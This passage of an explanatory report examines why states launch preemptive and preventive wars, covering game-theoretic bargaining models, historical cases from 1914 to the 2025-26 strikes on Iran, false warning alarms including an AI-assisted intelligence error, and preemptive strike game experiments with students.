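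According to Powell, these deals fail because a side loses power by waiting. Arlen has a 0.7 chance of winning if it attacks tonight, but only a 0.3 chance if it makes an offer instead and Boria responds by attacking. Neither side has gained or lost a weapon, but Arlen's chance has fallen by 40 percentage points because it let Boria move first. A government in long-term decline faces the same kind of loss over a longer period.

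To compare preemptive and preventive war, Powell measures the cost of war as d, the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If both sides care enough about the future, peace breaks down when

- **first-strike advantage × (1 − d) > d**, for preemptive war;
- **shift in power × (1 − d) > d**, for preventive war.

The shift in power is how much the declining side's chance of winning falls from one round of bargaining to the next. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the limit is 25 percentage points in both conditions.

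Suppose that each side has a 65 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 35 per cent chance if it is attacked first, a first-strike advantage of 30 percentage points. If four-fifths of the prize survives the war, attacking first is worth 0.52 of the prize to either side. Giving both sides that much in peacetime would take 1.04 of the prize, so under any peaceful division at least one side does better by attacking first.

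Now suppose that there is no first-strike advantage and the seabed yields 1 every year. Arlen's chance of winning a war is 0.5 this year and will be 0.2 from next year. If Arlen fights now, it can expect 0.40 a year from then on. Once Boria is stronger, it can expect 0.64 a year from fighting, so it will leave Arlen no more than 0.36. To make up for this, Boria can at most give Arlen the entire yield this year. Arlen would then get 0.60 more this year than it would by fighting, but 0.04 less every year after that, so after 15 years it is worse off for having waited. Boria would be willing to promise Arlen 0.40 a year for ever, but next year it would have no reason to keep that promise.

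A 30-point decline spread evenly over ten years stays well below Powell's limit each year, and the rising side can avoid war by making concessions as it goes. A first-strike advantage leaves no time for gradual concessions, because the entire shift happens as soon as one side lets the other move first. It also gives both sides a reason to attack, while a decline gives only the declining side a reason.

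The 25-point limit also applies to disputes over sources of military strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state may fear that giving up part of such a territory will weaken it and lead to further demands. Fearon found in later work that this fear does not cause war if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. According to Powell, war is certain only when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, shifts those odds by at least 25 points.

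Powell also describes how war can start without any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, so a government may decide that fighting one war would be cheaper than paying for deterrence indefinitely. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, and worried that the United States would have to be ready to retaliate "on an instantaneous basis". A large first-strike advantage would add to the cost of deterrence because any lapse in readiness would be more dangerous.

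Better information sometimes makes war more likely. During the 1930s, British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident about his aims and concluded that they would rather fight than accept them. Powell uses this case against models in which war happens only because the two sides lack information. Such models cannot describe a government that decides to fight because it has learned what its adversary wants.

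### Peace that depends on confidence

If the side that attacks first has a 0.6 chance of winning and the other side has a 0.4 chance, neither Arlen nor Boria gains by attacking when it expects the other to accept an equal split of the seabed. But each does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. The table gives the value of each outcome to Arlen, assuming even odds if both attack at once. Boria's values are the same with the roles reversed.

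| | Boria keeps the peace | Boria attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Arlen keeps the peace | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Arlen attacks | 0.45 | 0.35 |

This is an assurance game in which Arlen is willing to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack by Boria is above one in three. Common knowledge of the figures makes peace possible but not certain, because if each government expects the other to attack, striking is the right choice for both.

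Fearon does not take this danger very seriously. He thinks two governments could easily solve the problem by talking, and that it would be far-fetched for them to fail if coordination were the only difficulty. He also cites an earlier article by Powell, which found no reciprocal fear of surprise attack between rational adversaries. That agrees with Schelling's threshold model, in which a small danger does not grow through suspicion alone. Powell adds that the existence of a bad outcome is a weak explanation for war without a theory of why the two sides would end up there.

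*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel 2008), a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, offers such a theory. In each period of its model, two sides choose whether to attack. The value of peace varies, and each side makes its own very accurate estimate of it. The two sides differ only slightly in how they read the same facts, and they dislike war equally, unlike the leaders in the Hobbesian trap.

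Three other values matter:

- F is the value of attacking a peaceful rival.
- W is the value of attacking at the same time as the rival.
- S is the value of being peaceful when the rival attacks.

The predatory incentive is F minus the value of lasting peace, and the preemptive incentive is W − S. In the seabed example, F is 0.45, W is 0.35 and S is 0.25. If everything is common knowledge, peace is possible whenever lasting peace is worth at least F, regardless of W and S.

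Suppose instead that each government estimates the value of peace to within 0.001, and that both arrive at 0.500. Both know that peace is better than a surprise attack, and each knows that the other knows it. But as far as Arlen knows, Boria's estimate could be as low as 0.498, and if it were, Boria would think Arlen's could be as low as 0.496. After about 25 such steps the figure reaches 0.45, where peace is no better than a surprise attack. The governments therefore have more than 20 levels of shared knowledge that peace is better, but they do not have common knowledge of it.

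The missing steps matter because a government that estimated peace at less than 0.45 would attack whatever it expected its rival to do. A government with an estimate slightly above 0.45 would think that its rival's might well be below, and it would attack to avoid being caught unprepared. This gives governments with slightly higher estimates a reason to attack too. The fear stops spreading only at the point where a government would keep the peace even if it thought its rival equally likely to attack or not. For two equal rivals, peace must then be worth at least

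**F + W − S,**

which is 0.55 in the example. Peace is worth only 0.50, so both governments attack, and making their estimates even more accurate would not change the result.

In the seabed example, this test halves the largest first-strike advantage at which an equal split can hold. The limit is 0.30, the two sides' combined costs of war, under common knowledge, and falls to 0.15 when their estimates differ slightly. An equal split therefore passes the stricter test if the chance of winning is 0.55 for the side that strikes first and 0.45 for the other, but fails it if the chances are 0.6 and 0.4.

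The result depends on players who reason through 25 steps, which few governments do. But a less careful government could still reach the same decision. If it has no idea what its rival will do and so gives an attack even odds, it will keep the peace only when peace passes the same test.

### Weapons that deter and frighten

When both sides acquire more destructive weapons, war becomes worse for everyone, so F, W and S all fall. If everything is common knowledge, this can only help keep the peace, because the temptation to attack a peaceful rival becomes weaker. If the rivals' estimates differ slightly, the effect also depends on how much worse it becomes to be caught unprepared. The next table shows this with invented figures for two equal rivals, with peace worth 0.50 throughout.

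| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | Value peace needs with common knowledge | Value peace needs with slightly different estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Overwhelming | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The intermediate weapons barely reduce what an attacker can expect but halve what an unprepared victim can. They make peace easier to keep if everything is common knowledge, but impossible if the estimates differ. The overwhelming weapons support peace in both cases because they leave almost nothing to gain from any kind of attack.

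Chassang and Padró i Miquel use this pattern to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent a direct war between the superpowers, while semi-automatic rifles seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They take these widely held views as their starting point and do not test the explanation against data. Their result for nuclear weapons also depends on the assumption that, with very large arsenals, a side caught by surprise does hardly any worse than it would if both sides attacked at the same moment. If an attack could destroy the victim's arsenal, this assumption would fail, and nuclear weapons might be as dangerous as the weapons in the middle row.

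Slight differences in estimates also change the effect of unequal strength. With common knowledge, inequality only makes peace harder, because the stronger side has more to gain from an attack. When estimates differ slightly, inequality can also reduce both sides' fear, because the stronger side loses little if the weaker one strikes first, and the weaker side gains little by doing so. Peace between unequal rivals then depends on whether the product of their losses from starting a war exceeds the product of their preemptive incentives.

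Suppose peace is worth 0.50 to both sides. The stronger side can expect 0.48 from a surprise attack and the weaker side 0.10, and each has a preemptive incentive of only 0.02. Attacking would therefore leave the stronger side 0.02 worse off than peace and the weaker side 0.40 worse off. The product of these losses is 0.008, which is larger than the product of the two preemptive incentives, 0.0004, so peace survives. It did not survive in the earlier example of equal rivals with chances of 0.6 and 0.4. The weaker side must still have enough weapons to keep the stronger side's expected gain from attacking below the value of peace.

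The same reasoning applies to a promise by outsiders to stop a war. If everything is common knowledge, the promise encourages attack, because the attacker keeps its early gains and avoids a long war. If estimates differ, the promise also limits what a victim can lose, which reduces the fear that leads to preemption. The promise is most useful in wars where the victim's position keeps getting worse relative to the attacker's.

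Purely defensive weapons can do harm when only one side has them. In a related conference paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that these weapons limit the other side's ability to retaliate, which makes attacking more tempting for the side that has them.

### When aggression comes from fear

A government that expects its rival to be aggressive may strike first or back down. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models what determines which it does. In the model, each of two states can send troops into disputed territory. If only one does, the other chooses between giving way and fighting, and the side that moved first has better odds in the fight. If both send troops, war follows automatically.

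When each side would lose little from war and moving first is a large advantage, each becomes more aggressive if it expects aggression from the other, as in Schelling's account of surprise attack. Otherwise the situation is like the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each side then acts aggressively out of a lack of fear, because it expects the other to give way.

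The boundary depends on how much the two sides value what they already hold. Suppose two equally strong sides each start with half the territory, and each values its half at 71 per cent of the whole because losing its own land hurts more than gaining the rival's helps. If war costs more than about 21 per cent of the whole territory's value, the game is always chicken. If war costs 10 per cent, the game changes from chicken to one driven by fear once moving first raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 79 per cent.

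A defence system that made war much less damaging could therefore move two states from a game of chicken into a situation driven by fear. But making war more damaging does not always make it less likely. When the damage is low to begin with, an increase leads each side to expect larger concessions, which encourages both to send troops.

A game of chicken is possible only if a state that has held back still has time to give way. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a surprise attack that leads straight to war would remove this option. The prospect of a very damaging war, combined with a large first-mover advantage, could then produce fear. The finding that very damaging wars turn into games of chicken therefore offers little reassurance when the threat is a sudden attack on a country's forces.

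### What talk can do

Fearon's view that talking would solve the coordination problem faces an old objection. Every leader, even one about to attack, wants the rival to be peaceful. If a friendly message makes the rival more peaceful, every leader will send one, so the messages will carry no information.

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström find a way around this objection. Their model has three groups of leaders, who differ in how costly they find aggression. Before acting, each leader says either "hawk" or "dove":

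- Very tough leaders say "dove" and then act aggressively.
- Fairly tough leaders say "hawk" and then do whatever they expect the other side to do.
- Peaceable leaders say "dove" and stay peaceful if the other side says it too.

Two leaders who both say "hawk" keep the peace, because only fairly tough leaders say it and neither wants to fight a peaceful rival. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both act aggressively. Fairly tough leaders accept this risk because they most want to know what the other side will do, and saying "hawk" always lets them find out. By identifying themselves, they help the peaceable leaders, because they break the chain by which fear spreads in the Hobbesian trap.

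In the earlier example of the trap, the costs of attacking range from 0 to 9. If the gain from attacking a peaceful rival is only 0.01 instead of 1, just one leader in 900 wants to attack whatever the rival does, yet without talk every leader attacks. The equations in *The Hobbesian Trap*, where Baliga and Sjöström restate the model, imply that with talk about 90 per cent of leaders are peaceable and about 82 per cent of encounters end in peace.

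Talk fails at the original gain of 1 because the equations have no solution once the gain exceeds about 0.86. Above that level, very tough leaders are so common that it is too risky for the others to trust a friendly message.

The 2004 article is mainly about decisions to acquire weapons, and its result about talk is irrelevant to the outbreak of war if leaders see a large advantage in striking first. Baliga and Sjöström write that each leader then probably wants to attack even a peaceful rival, so the problem becomes one of deterrence. Talk also cannot repair an unreliable warning system, the source of danger in Schelling's second model. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) showed that communication may fail to reduce tension in a model where two sides read the same facts slightly differently.

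### Messages and inspections that make things worse

A public message from someone outside government can start a war that neither government wants. Baliga and Sjöström model an extremist in one country who wants its leader to attack and knows how close the leader is to attacking. Their example of a provocation is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada.

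In the model, the extremist speaks out only if this will tip a wavering leader into attacking. Both governments know what the extremist wants, but each still reacts because it expects the other to react and would be exposed if it alone ignored the provocation. Even silence causes alarm, since it may mean that the leader is already so aggressive that no provocation is needed.

Inspections can do harm when a weak state faces two possible kinds of attack. Suppose Boria, a weak state, doesn't know whether a great power is greedy or fearful. A greedy power will invade unless it sees at least a 30 per cent chance that Boria has a powerful weapon. A fearful power will attack if it thinks that chance is above 60 per cent. Boria runs a weapons programme with a 40 per cent chance of success and hides the result, so neither kind of power attacks. If an inspector published the result, a fearful power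 would attack if the programme had succeeded, and a greedy one would invade if it had failed.

Secrecy makes sense for Boria only if it is unsure of the great power's motives. It would gladly prove that it had no weapon if it knew the great power was only fearful, or show any weapon it had if it knew the great power was only greedy. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Saddam Hussein may have had such mixed motives for secrecy, first to avoid attack while he had banned weapons, and later to deter attack by leaving doubt about whether he still had them.

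### What knowledge does in three situations

Whether information can prevent a preemptive attack depends on the size of the first-strike advantage. The table uses the seabed example, with an equal split and war costs of 0.15 for each side.

| First-strike advantage | Arlen's best choice | What knowledge can do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.30 | Attack, whatever Boria does | It confirms that attacking pays. |
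| Between 0 and 0.30 | Do whatever Boria does | Common knowledge makes peace possible. Above 0.15, even very accurate private estimates are not enough. |
| Zero or less | No gain from attacking, even if Boria is about to | It can correct a mistaken belief that striking first would help. |

When each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and sharing information can help only if it changes the situation itself. For example, if Boria discovers and closes Arlen's hidden access, Arlen's chance of winning by surprise falls. Peace then becomes possible because Arlen has lost a capability, without the two governments needing to trust each other more.

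When peace depends on confidence, a public exchange of information is more useful than equally accurate spying, but it does not always calm both sides. If the exchange shows that Boria's leaders really want war, Arlen has a good reason to strike.

When striking first brings no gain, Arlen can wait even after a convincing warning. But if Boria wrongly believes that a surprise attack would disarm Arlen, Boria will act as though striking first brings a large advantage. Arlen therefore has good reason to show Boria the evidence that such an attack would not disarm it.

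Baliga and Sjöström divide leaders into those who always attack, those who match their rival and those who never attack, and a leader of one kind may face a leader of another. If Boria always attacks, knowing this gives Arlen a reason to fight, unless Arlen gains nothing by moving first.

Preventive war is possible in all three situations. In the example where Arlen's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.2, Arlen did better by fighting early, although neither side gained anything by striking first.

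## The historical record: preemptive wars, preventive wars and false alarms

Very few wars have started because one government expected an immediate attack by another. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for such wars in the period since 1815. He called a war preemptive if the attacker fought mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. *Striking First* reports that he found three: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

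Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used a looser rule and got a much larger number. The paper examined 79 major interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1997, using databases that label each state as either content with the existing order or eager to change it. Lindley assumed that contented states acted out of fear when they attacked discontented ones. By this test, between 19 and 33 per cent of the wars were preemptive or preventive, depending on the coding, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. Reiter's three wars would be about 4 per cent of the same list.

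The databases do not record how close the feared attack was, so Lindley cannot separate preemption from prevention. The two counts use different rules, so subtracting one from the other would be unreliable, but together they suggest that prevention has been several times more common. Lindley also found that the states classed as fearful had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, while the discontented attackers had at least twice the power of their victims. This fits the idea that the fearful states fought out of desperation, although a contented state can also go to war for other reasons, such as a promise to an ally.

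### Why governments wait

A government that strikes first may lose the support of its allies and frighten other states into uniting against it. Israel faced this problem on the morning of 6 October 1973, when its leaders learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to bomb first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, because Israel would need American help, which it might not get if it seemed to have started the war. *Striking First* cites this decision as a case where political drawbacks outweighed even a considerable military advantage.

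The invented states of Arlen and Boria show how much losing an ally can matter. In the original figures, peace was worth 100 to Arlen, striking first 70 and absorbing a strike 30, so the break-even probability of attack was 43 per cent. If Arlen would also lose an ally worth 20 by striking first, the break-even probability rises to 71 per cent. If the ally is worth 40, Arlen gains nothing by striking first even when it is certain of an attack. Meir was nearly certain, so she must have thought that losing American support would cancel the whole advantage of striking first.

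In *A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities*, Betts (2003) puts more weight on uncertainty than on international law in explaining what keeps states from striking first. Betts knows of no government that thought a war strategically necessary and gave it up because international law forbade it. But a state that sees its rival mobilise can rarely tell whether the rival is preparing to attack or is merely afraid, and it would certainly suffer losses by starting a war, even though the rival might never attack. States that do plan an attack usually try to hide it, which leaves the victim with no warning to act on. American forces would have been justified in bombing the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor, but they did not know where the carriers were.

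Reiter adds that leaders know about the danger of preemption and use diplomacy to avoid wars that neither side wants. If he is right, preemptive wars are rare partly because governments have taken the danger seriously.

### July 1914

The First World War is the most disputed of Reiter's three cases. German planners expected to fight France and Russia together and thought that Germany could defeat either alone. They therefore planned to defeat France within weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army, and then move their troops east. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not left Germany less time to defeat France. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising.

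Russia's leaders, by contrast, could regard mobilisation as a precaution, because their army could stand at the frontier for weeks without attacking. They also knew that it would take longer to assemble than Germany's, which made a late start dangerous. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on 1 August. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have learned of the secret plan for Liège only on 31 July, so Russian ministers could hardly have known how little time their order left him.

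In 1914, almost all of Europe's general staffs believed that attackers had the advantage. The American Civil War and the Boer War had already given them reasons to doubt this, and machine guns and barbed wire soon proved them wrong. Much of the first-strike advantage was therefore imaginary, but belief in it still influenced decisions. Betts treats the First World War as the clearest warning against preemption, because once one power began to mobilise, the others felt they had to follow or risk being caught unprepared.

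Others doubt that this fear caused the war. Scott Sagan argues that the powers were keeping promises to their allies, which would take the case off Reiter's list. Some historians and political scientists, including Fritz Fischer and Dale Copeland, consider it a preventive war. Russia was industrialising, improving its railways and rearming under a programme due to finish in 1917, while Germany's ally Austria-Hungary seemed to be in decline. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had said in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better.

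Germany's conduct in the last week of July supports the preventive reading. According to the political scientist Jack Levy, German leaders wanted war but insisted that Russia mobilise first. A government whose main concern was striking first would not have given its enemy a head start. Waiting made sense for leaders who had already accepted war and wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, so that German socialists would support the war and Britain might stay out.

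The fear of losing time explains the haste of the last three days much better than it explains why Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia. Fearon doubts that the governments of 1914 thought war was certain regardless of what they agreed, which supports the same conclusion. German leaders were less afraid of a sudden Russian invasion than of losing the few weeks in which they thought their plan could work, so even their haste did not quite come from a fear of surprise attack.

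### June 1967, and Korea

In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent his army into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. At the end of the month, Jordan put its army under Egyptian command. On 5 June Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields and destroyed most of its air force on the ground within hours.

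The first-strike advantage in this case was real, and both sides knew about it. Egypt's military leaders had prepared an air attack for late May, but Nasser cancelled it after American and Soviet warnings. On 2 June he told his commanders to expect an Israeli attack within days. His air force chief objected to letting Israel strike first, but Nasser thought that striking first would do Egypt too much political harm. Egypt therefore waited, and it lost its air force when the attack came almost exactly when Nasser had predicted.

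Betts regards Israel's decision as the only clearly justified preemption on Reiter's list, because the evidence that the Arab states were preparing to attack was as good as such evidence ever gets. Israel was small enough for an Arab offensive to cut it into pieces. It also had to call up its reserves to match the Arab armies, and keeping them away from their civilian jobs for long would have wrecked the economy.

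It is less clear that Egypt was about to attack. American intelligence agencies thought in late May that it was not, and that Israel would win quickly whoever struck first. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff during the war, said in 1968 that the two divisions Nasser sent into Sinai in mid-May would not have been enough for an offensive. Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was really going to attack.

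These remarks do not by themselves remove the war from Reiter's list, because his rule concerns what the attacker believed at the time. But the cost of keeping the reserves mobilised gave Israel a reason to strike soon even if it thought an Egyptian attack unlikely. This resembles Powell's account of a state going to war because deterring its rival has become too expensive. An essay on E-International Relations, a website for students and scholars, puts more weight on the public mood, contrasting the Israelis' sense of vulnerability in 1967 with the very different political climate of 1973. The first-strike advantage alone cannot explain both decisions, since Israel struck in 1967, when the threat was disputed, and waited in 1973, when its leaders were almost sure of an attack.

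China's case in 1950 depends even more on belief. Its leaders feared that American forces advancing through North Korea to the Yalu River, the Chinese border, would go on to attack China. Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. If he is right, one of the three preemptive wars since 1815 began with a mistaken forecast, and better information about American intentions, if China's leaders had believed it, might have prevented the war.

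### The attacks on Iran

Governments that launch preventive attacks often describe them as preemptive. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile bases and military commanders, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the first attack a "preemptive strike". But Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the attack that day by saying that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, or perhaps a few months.

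Netanyahu's argument is a preventive one, because Iran could not have been about to use a weapon it had not built. Whether it was building one was also disputed. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that American agencies did not think it was. The timing also fits prevention, because Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah in 2024 and could expect both to recover if it waited. President Donald Trump said the American aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, which also concerns a future capability rather than an imminent attack.

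The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign that the United States called Operation Epic Fury. Two days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a reason that does have the form of preemption. He said the United States had expected Israel to attack Iran and Iran to respond by attacking American forces, and that waiting would have led to more American casualties. Trump then gave a different account, saying he thought Iran was going to attack first.

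According to Rubio, the danger to American forces came from Israel's plans. Israel's preventive attack gave the United States a reason for preemption, which Washington could have tried to remove by persuading Israel to wait. The standard definitions don't exclude such a case, but it is far from the usual one, in which a government can avoid being attacked only by striking first.

Preventive attacks may also achieve less than the attackers expect. Betts doubts that Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak delayed Iraq's weapons programme, because the reactor was not the critical part of the programme. Within a decade Iraq had learned to enrich uranium, and the raid may have encouraged the effort. In Iran's case, the attackers struck again after eight months.

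### Van Evera's reply

Stephen Van Evera, the offence-defence theorist, thinks that counts such as Reiter's leave out most of the harm. According to *Striking First*, he finds somewhat more preemptive wars than Reiter does, and stresses that the few that occurred were devastating and could happen again. Their rarity is limited comfort, because one of Reiter's three cases, the First World War, killed millions of people and helped to bring about the Second.

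Van Evera also argues that a first-move advantage, real or imagined, can cause wars that are not preemptive. A state that hopes to surprise its enemy has to hide its plans, its strength and sometimes its grievances. This leaves the enemy unsure what it needs to concede, as Russia was before 1904. In late 1941, Japan could not use the fleet approaching Hawaii to put pressure on the American negotiators, because mentioning it would have ruined the attack. Historians do not count the Pacific war as preemptive, but the value of surprise made diplomacy less able to prevent it.

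The bargaining models support part of this argument. *Preemptive War*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, notes that first-strike advantages too small to cause a war on their own can still contribute to wars of other types. A count of wars by main cause will leave out this contribution.

The influence of first-strike advantages is hard to measure. Almost every attacker hopes to gain something by moving first, so counting every war in which an attacker had this hope would make first-strike advantages seem to cause nearly all wars. A fairer test would be whether wars are more frequent when attacking is easier. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, looked at European wars with this question in mind and found only mixed support for the theory. Van Evera gives good reasons to think that Reiter's figure understates the harm done by first-strike advantages, but the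 historical evidence does not show by how much.

### Alarms that were wrong

Schelling's second model, in which each side sets the sensitivity of its own warning system, suggests also looking for evidence in warning errors that did not lead to fighting. Most warning errors have not, so a record of wars alone leaves them out.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber force. Somebody had let data from a simulated attack into the live system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert after about six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency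 command aircraft had left without him. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later wrote to President Jimmy Carter to protest about the danger.

The direct check worked because the stations did not depend on the computer that had made the mistake. The United States also had missile submarines at sea, so waiting six minutes did not risk its whole ability to retaliate. As Brezhnev's letter suggests, an error of this kind also gives the other side a reason to think an accidental attack is more likely.

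A state's calm response to an alarm in peacetime is weak evidence of how it would respond in a crisis. Suppose that Arlen's warning system detects 95 per cent of preparations for an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, an alarm raises it to only about 1 per cent. In a crisis where the chance is already one in 20, the same alarm raises it to 98 per cent. If a second, equally reliable and fully independent system then detects nothing, the chance falls to about 71 per cent. This is still well above the 43 per cent at which Arlen does better to strike, even though the equipment is no worse than in peacetime and the alarm may again be false.

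In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, AI contributed to a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed that the report had circulated in the US military in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

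Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation. One of CNN's four unnamed sources said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The purpose of boarding the ship would have been to stop a weapons programme, which is closer to prevention than to preemption, and nobody thought the ship was about to fire on anyone. The incident is therefore no evidence that AI makes false alarms about attacks more frequent. It does show how a language model's mistake can pass for an ordinary finding, because the report's familiar format hid how the analyst had reached it. If several offices had repeated the report, a commander might have counted one error as several separate confirmations.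 NORAD officers in 1979 could check their warning with stations that monitored the sky independently, but checking the 2026 report meant going back to the raw intelligence, and a commander who expects an attack within minutes might not have time for that.

### What a count of wars leaves out

Reiter's list contains only crises that ended in war, so it omits those in which leaders nearly struck first and those in which they backed down early because they feared the other side would strike first. American nuclear bombers were on high alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but a count of wars leaves that crisis out because neither superpower attacked.

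Even a long run of peaceful outcomes puts only a loose upper limit on the risk of a first strike in a crisis. Suppose that 20 serious crises between nuclear powers had all ended without one. If the risk in each had been 14 per cent, the chance of 20 peaceful outcomes would still have been about one in 20. A government facing its next crisis could not use that record to rule out a risk of one in ten.

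An attack that heads off a threat may also destroy the proof that the threat existed, according to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department. If Israel had not attacked in June 1967, it would probably have been clear within months whether Egypt was going to attack.

Small and secret attacks are also missing. Lindley counts only wars with more than 1,000 battle casualties, which excludes the Osirak raid. *Striking First* acknowledges that its case studies cannot include covert attacks that have stayed covert. If a state secretly disabled its rival's computers because it believed the rival was about to do the same, the attack would not appear in either study.

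The record also depends on the weapons that states had. Since the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, which they built largely because strategists such as Wohlstetter feared that vulnerable bombers would invite one. That effort is part of the reason there has been no preemptive nuclear war. The absence of such a war is much weaker evidence of what the same governments would do if a new technology made their forces vulnerable again, or if their leaders wrongly believed that it had, as the general staffs of 1914 overestimated the power of the attack.

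## Experiments with people and simulations with language models

Psychologists can use experiments with students, computers and small sums of money to test whether fear of attack is enough to make people strike when they have nothing to gain. They can remove one side's ability to attack and see what changes, which historians cannot do with a real crisis such as that of June 1967. More recently, researchers have simulated crises in which language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the states.

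### The preemptive strike game

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi introduced the preemptive strike game in 2013. Two strangers sit at separate computers, each with 1,500 yen and a button they can push within a set time. Neither can see what the other is doing.

- If nobody pushes the button, both keep their 1,500 yen.
- If one player pushes it, that player pays 100 yen and the other loses 1,000, which leaves them with 1,400 and 500.
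- If both push, only the faster push counts, and the slower player loses 1,000 yen with no chance to hit back.

No player can finish with more than 1,500 yen, so players have no reason to attack out of greed. They do have a reason to attack out of fear, because a player who expects an attack can pay a small amount to avoid a large loss. They might also attack out of spite, since spending 100 yen can put a player 900 yen ahead of a stranger.

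To separate fear from the desire for a lead, the researchers took the attack button away from one player in some of the pairs. The other player could still buy the same lead but had nothing to fear. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reports that almost half of the players attacked in the ordinary game, but only one player in 26 attacked an opponent who had no button.

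Scruples may explain part of the difference, since some players who were willing to hurt a rival may have been ashamed to hurt someone defenceless. Even so, spite seems unlikely to have been the main motive, because attacks almost vanished when the victim could not fight back.

These results are also relevant to Schelling's first model, in which a small danger of attack does not grow through suspicion alone. Suppose both players are equally fast, so each gets 950 yen on average if both push. If q is the chance that the other player pushes, holding back is worth 1,500 − 1,000q yen on average and pushing is worth 1,400 − 450q yen. Pushing is better only if q is above about 18 per cent.

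The version with one button suggests that about 4 per cent of players attack without being afraid. If everyone knew this and trusted everyone else to reason correctly, the other 96 per cent would hold back, but almost half of players attacked. Most of them probably feared that the other player would attack out of fear rather than spite, which is the spiral Schelling was looking for.

With half of the players attacking, a newcomer would have earned more by attacking too, about 1,175 yen on average compared with 1,000 for holding back. The players knew the rules and each other's payoffs, but they had no reason to be confident about what the other would do, and peace in an assurance game depends on that confidence.

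### Rival groups and larger parties

Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. They lowered the stakes, giving each player 1,000 yen and making an attack cost the victim 500 yen. They also divided the students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent" in the instructions.

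About 19 per cent of the students attacked, and the rate was the same whether they faced a member of their own group or of the other group. The 2013 study had also found almost no difference, with 29 per cent attacking members of their own group and 32 per cent attacking members of the other. A trivial label is evidently not enough to make people more afraid of each other. The experiment did not test groups with a history of fighting, which might behave differently.

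Afterwards, the students rated how worried they had been that the other player would push first. On a seven-point scale, attackers averaged 5.5 and the rest 3.7. They already knew the result, so some attackers may have exaggerated their worry to justify themselves. Their answers to a question about satisfaction are less open to this doubt. Of the 34 attackers, 17 said they would have been happier if both players had held back, 12 were indifferent, and five preferred a successful attack. Fear therefore clearly fits half of the attackers and spite clearly fits at most five, while the indifferent ones could have had either motive.

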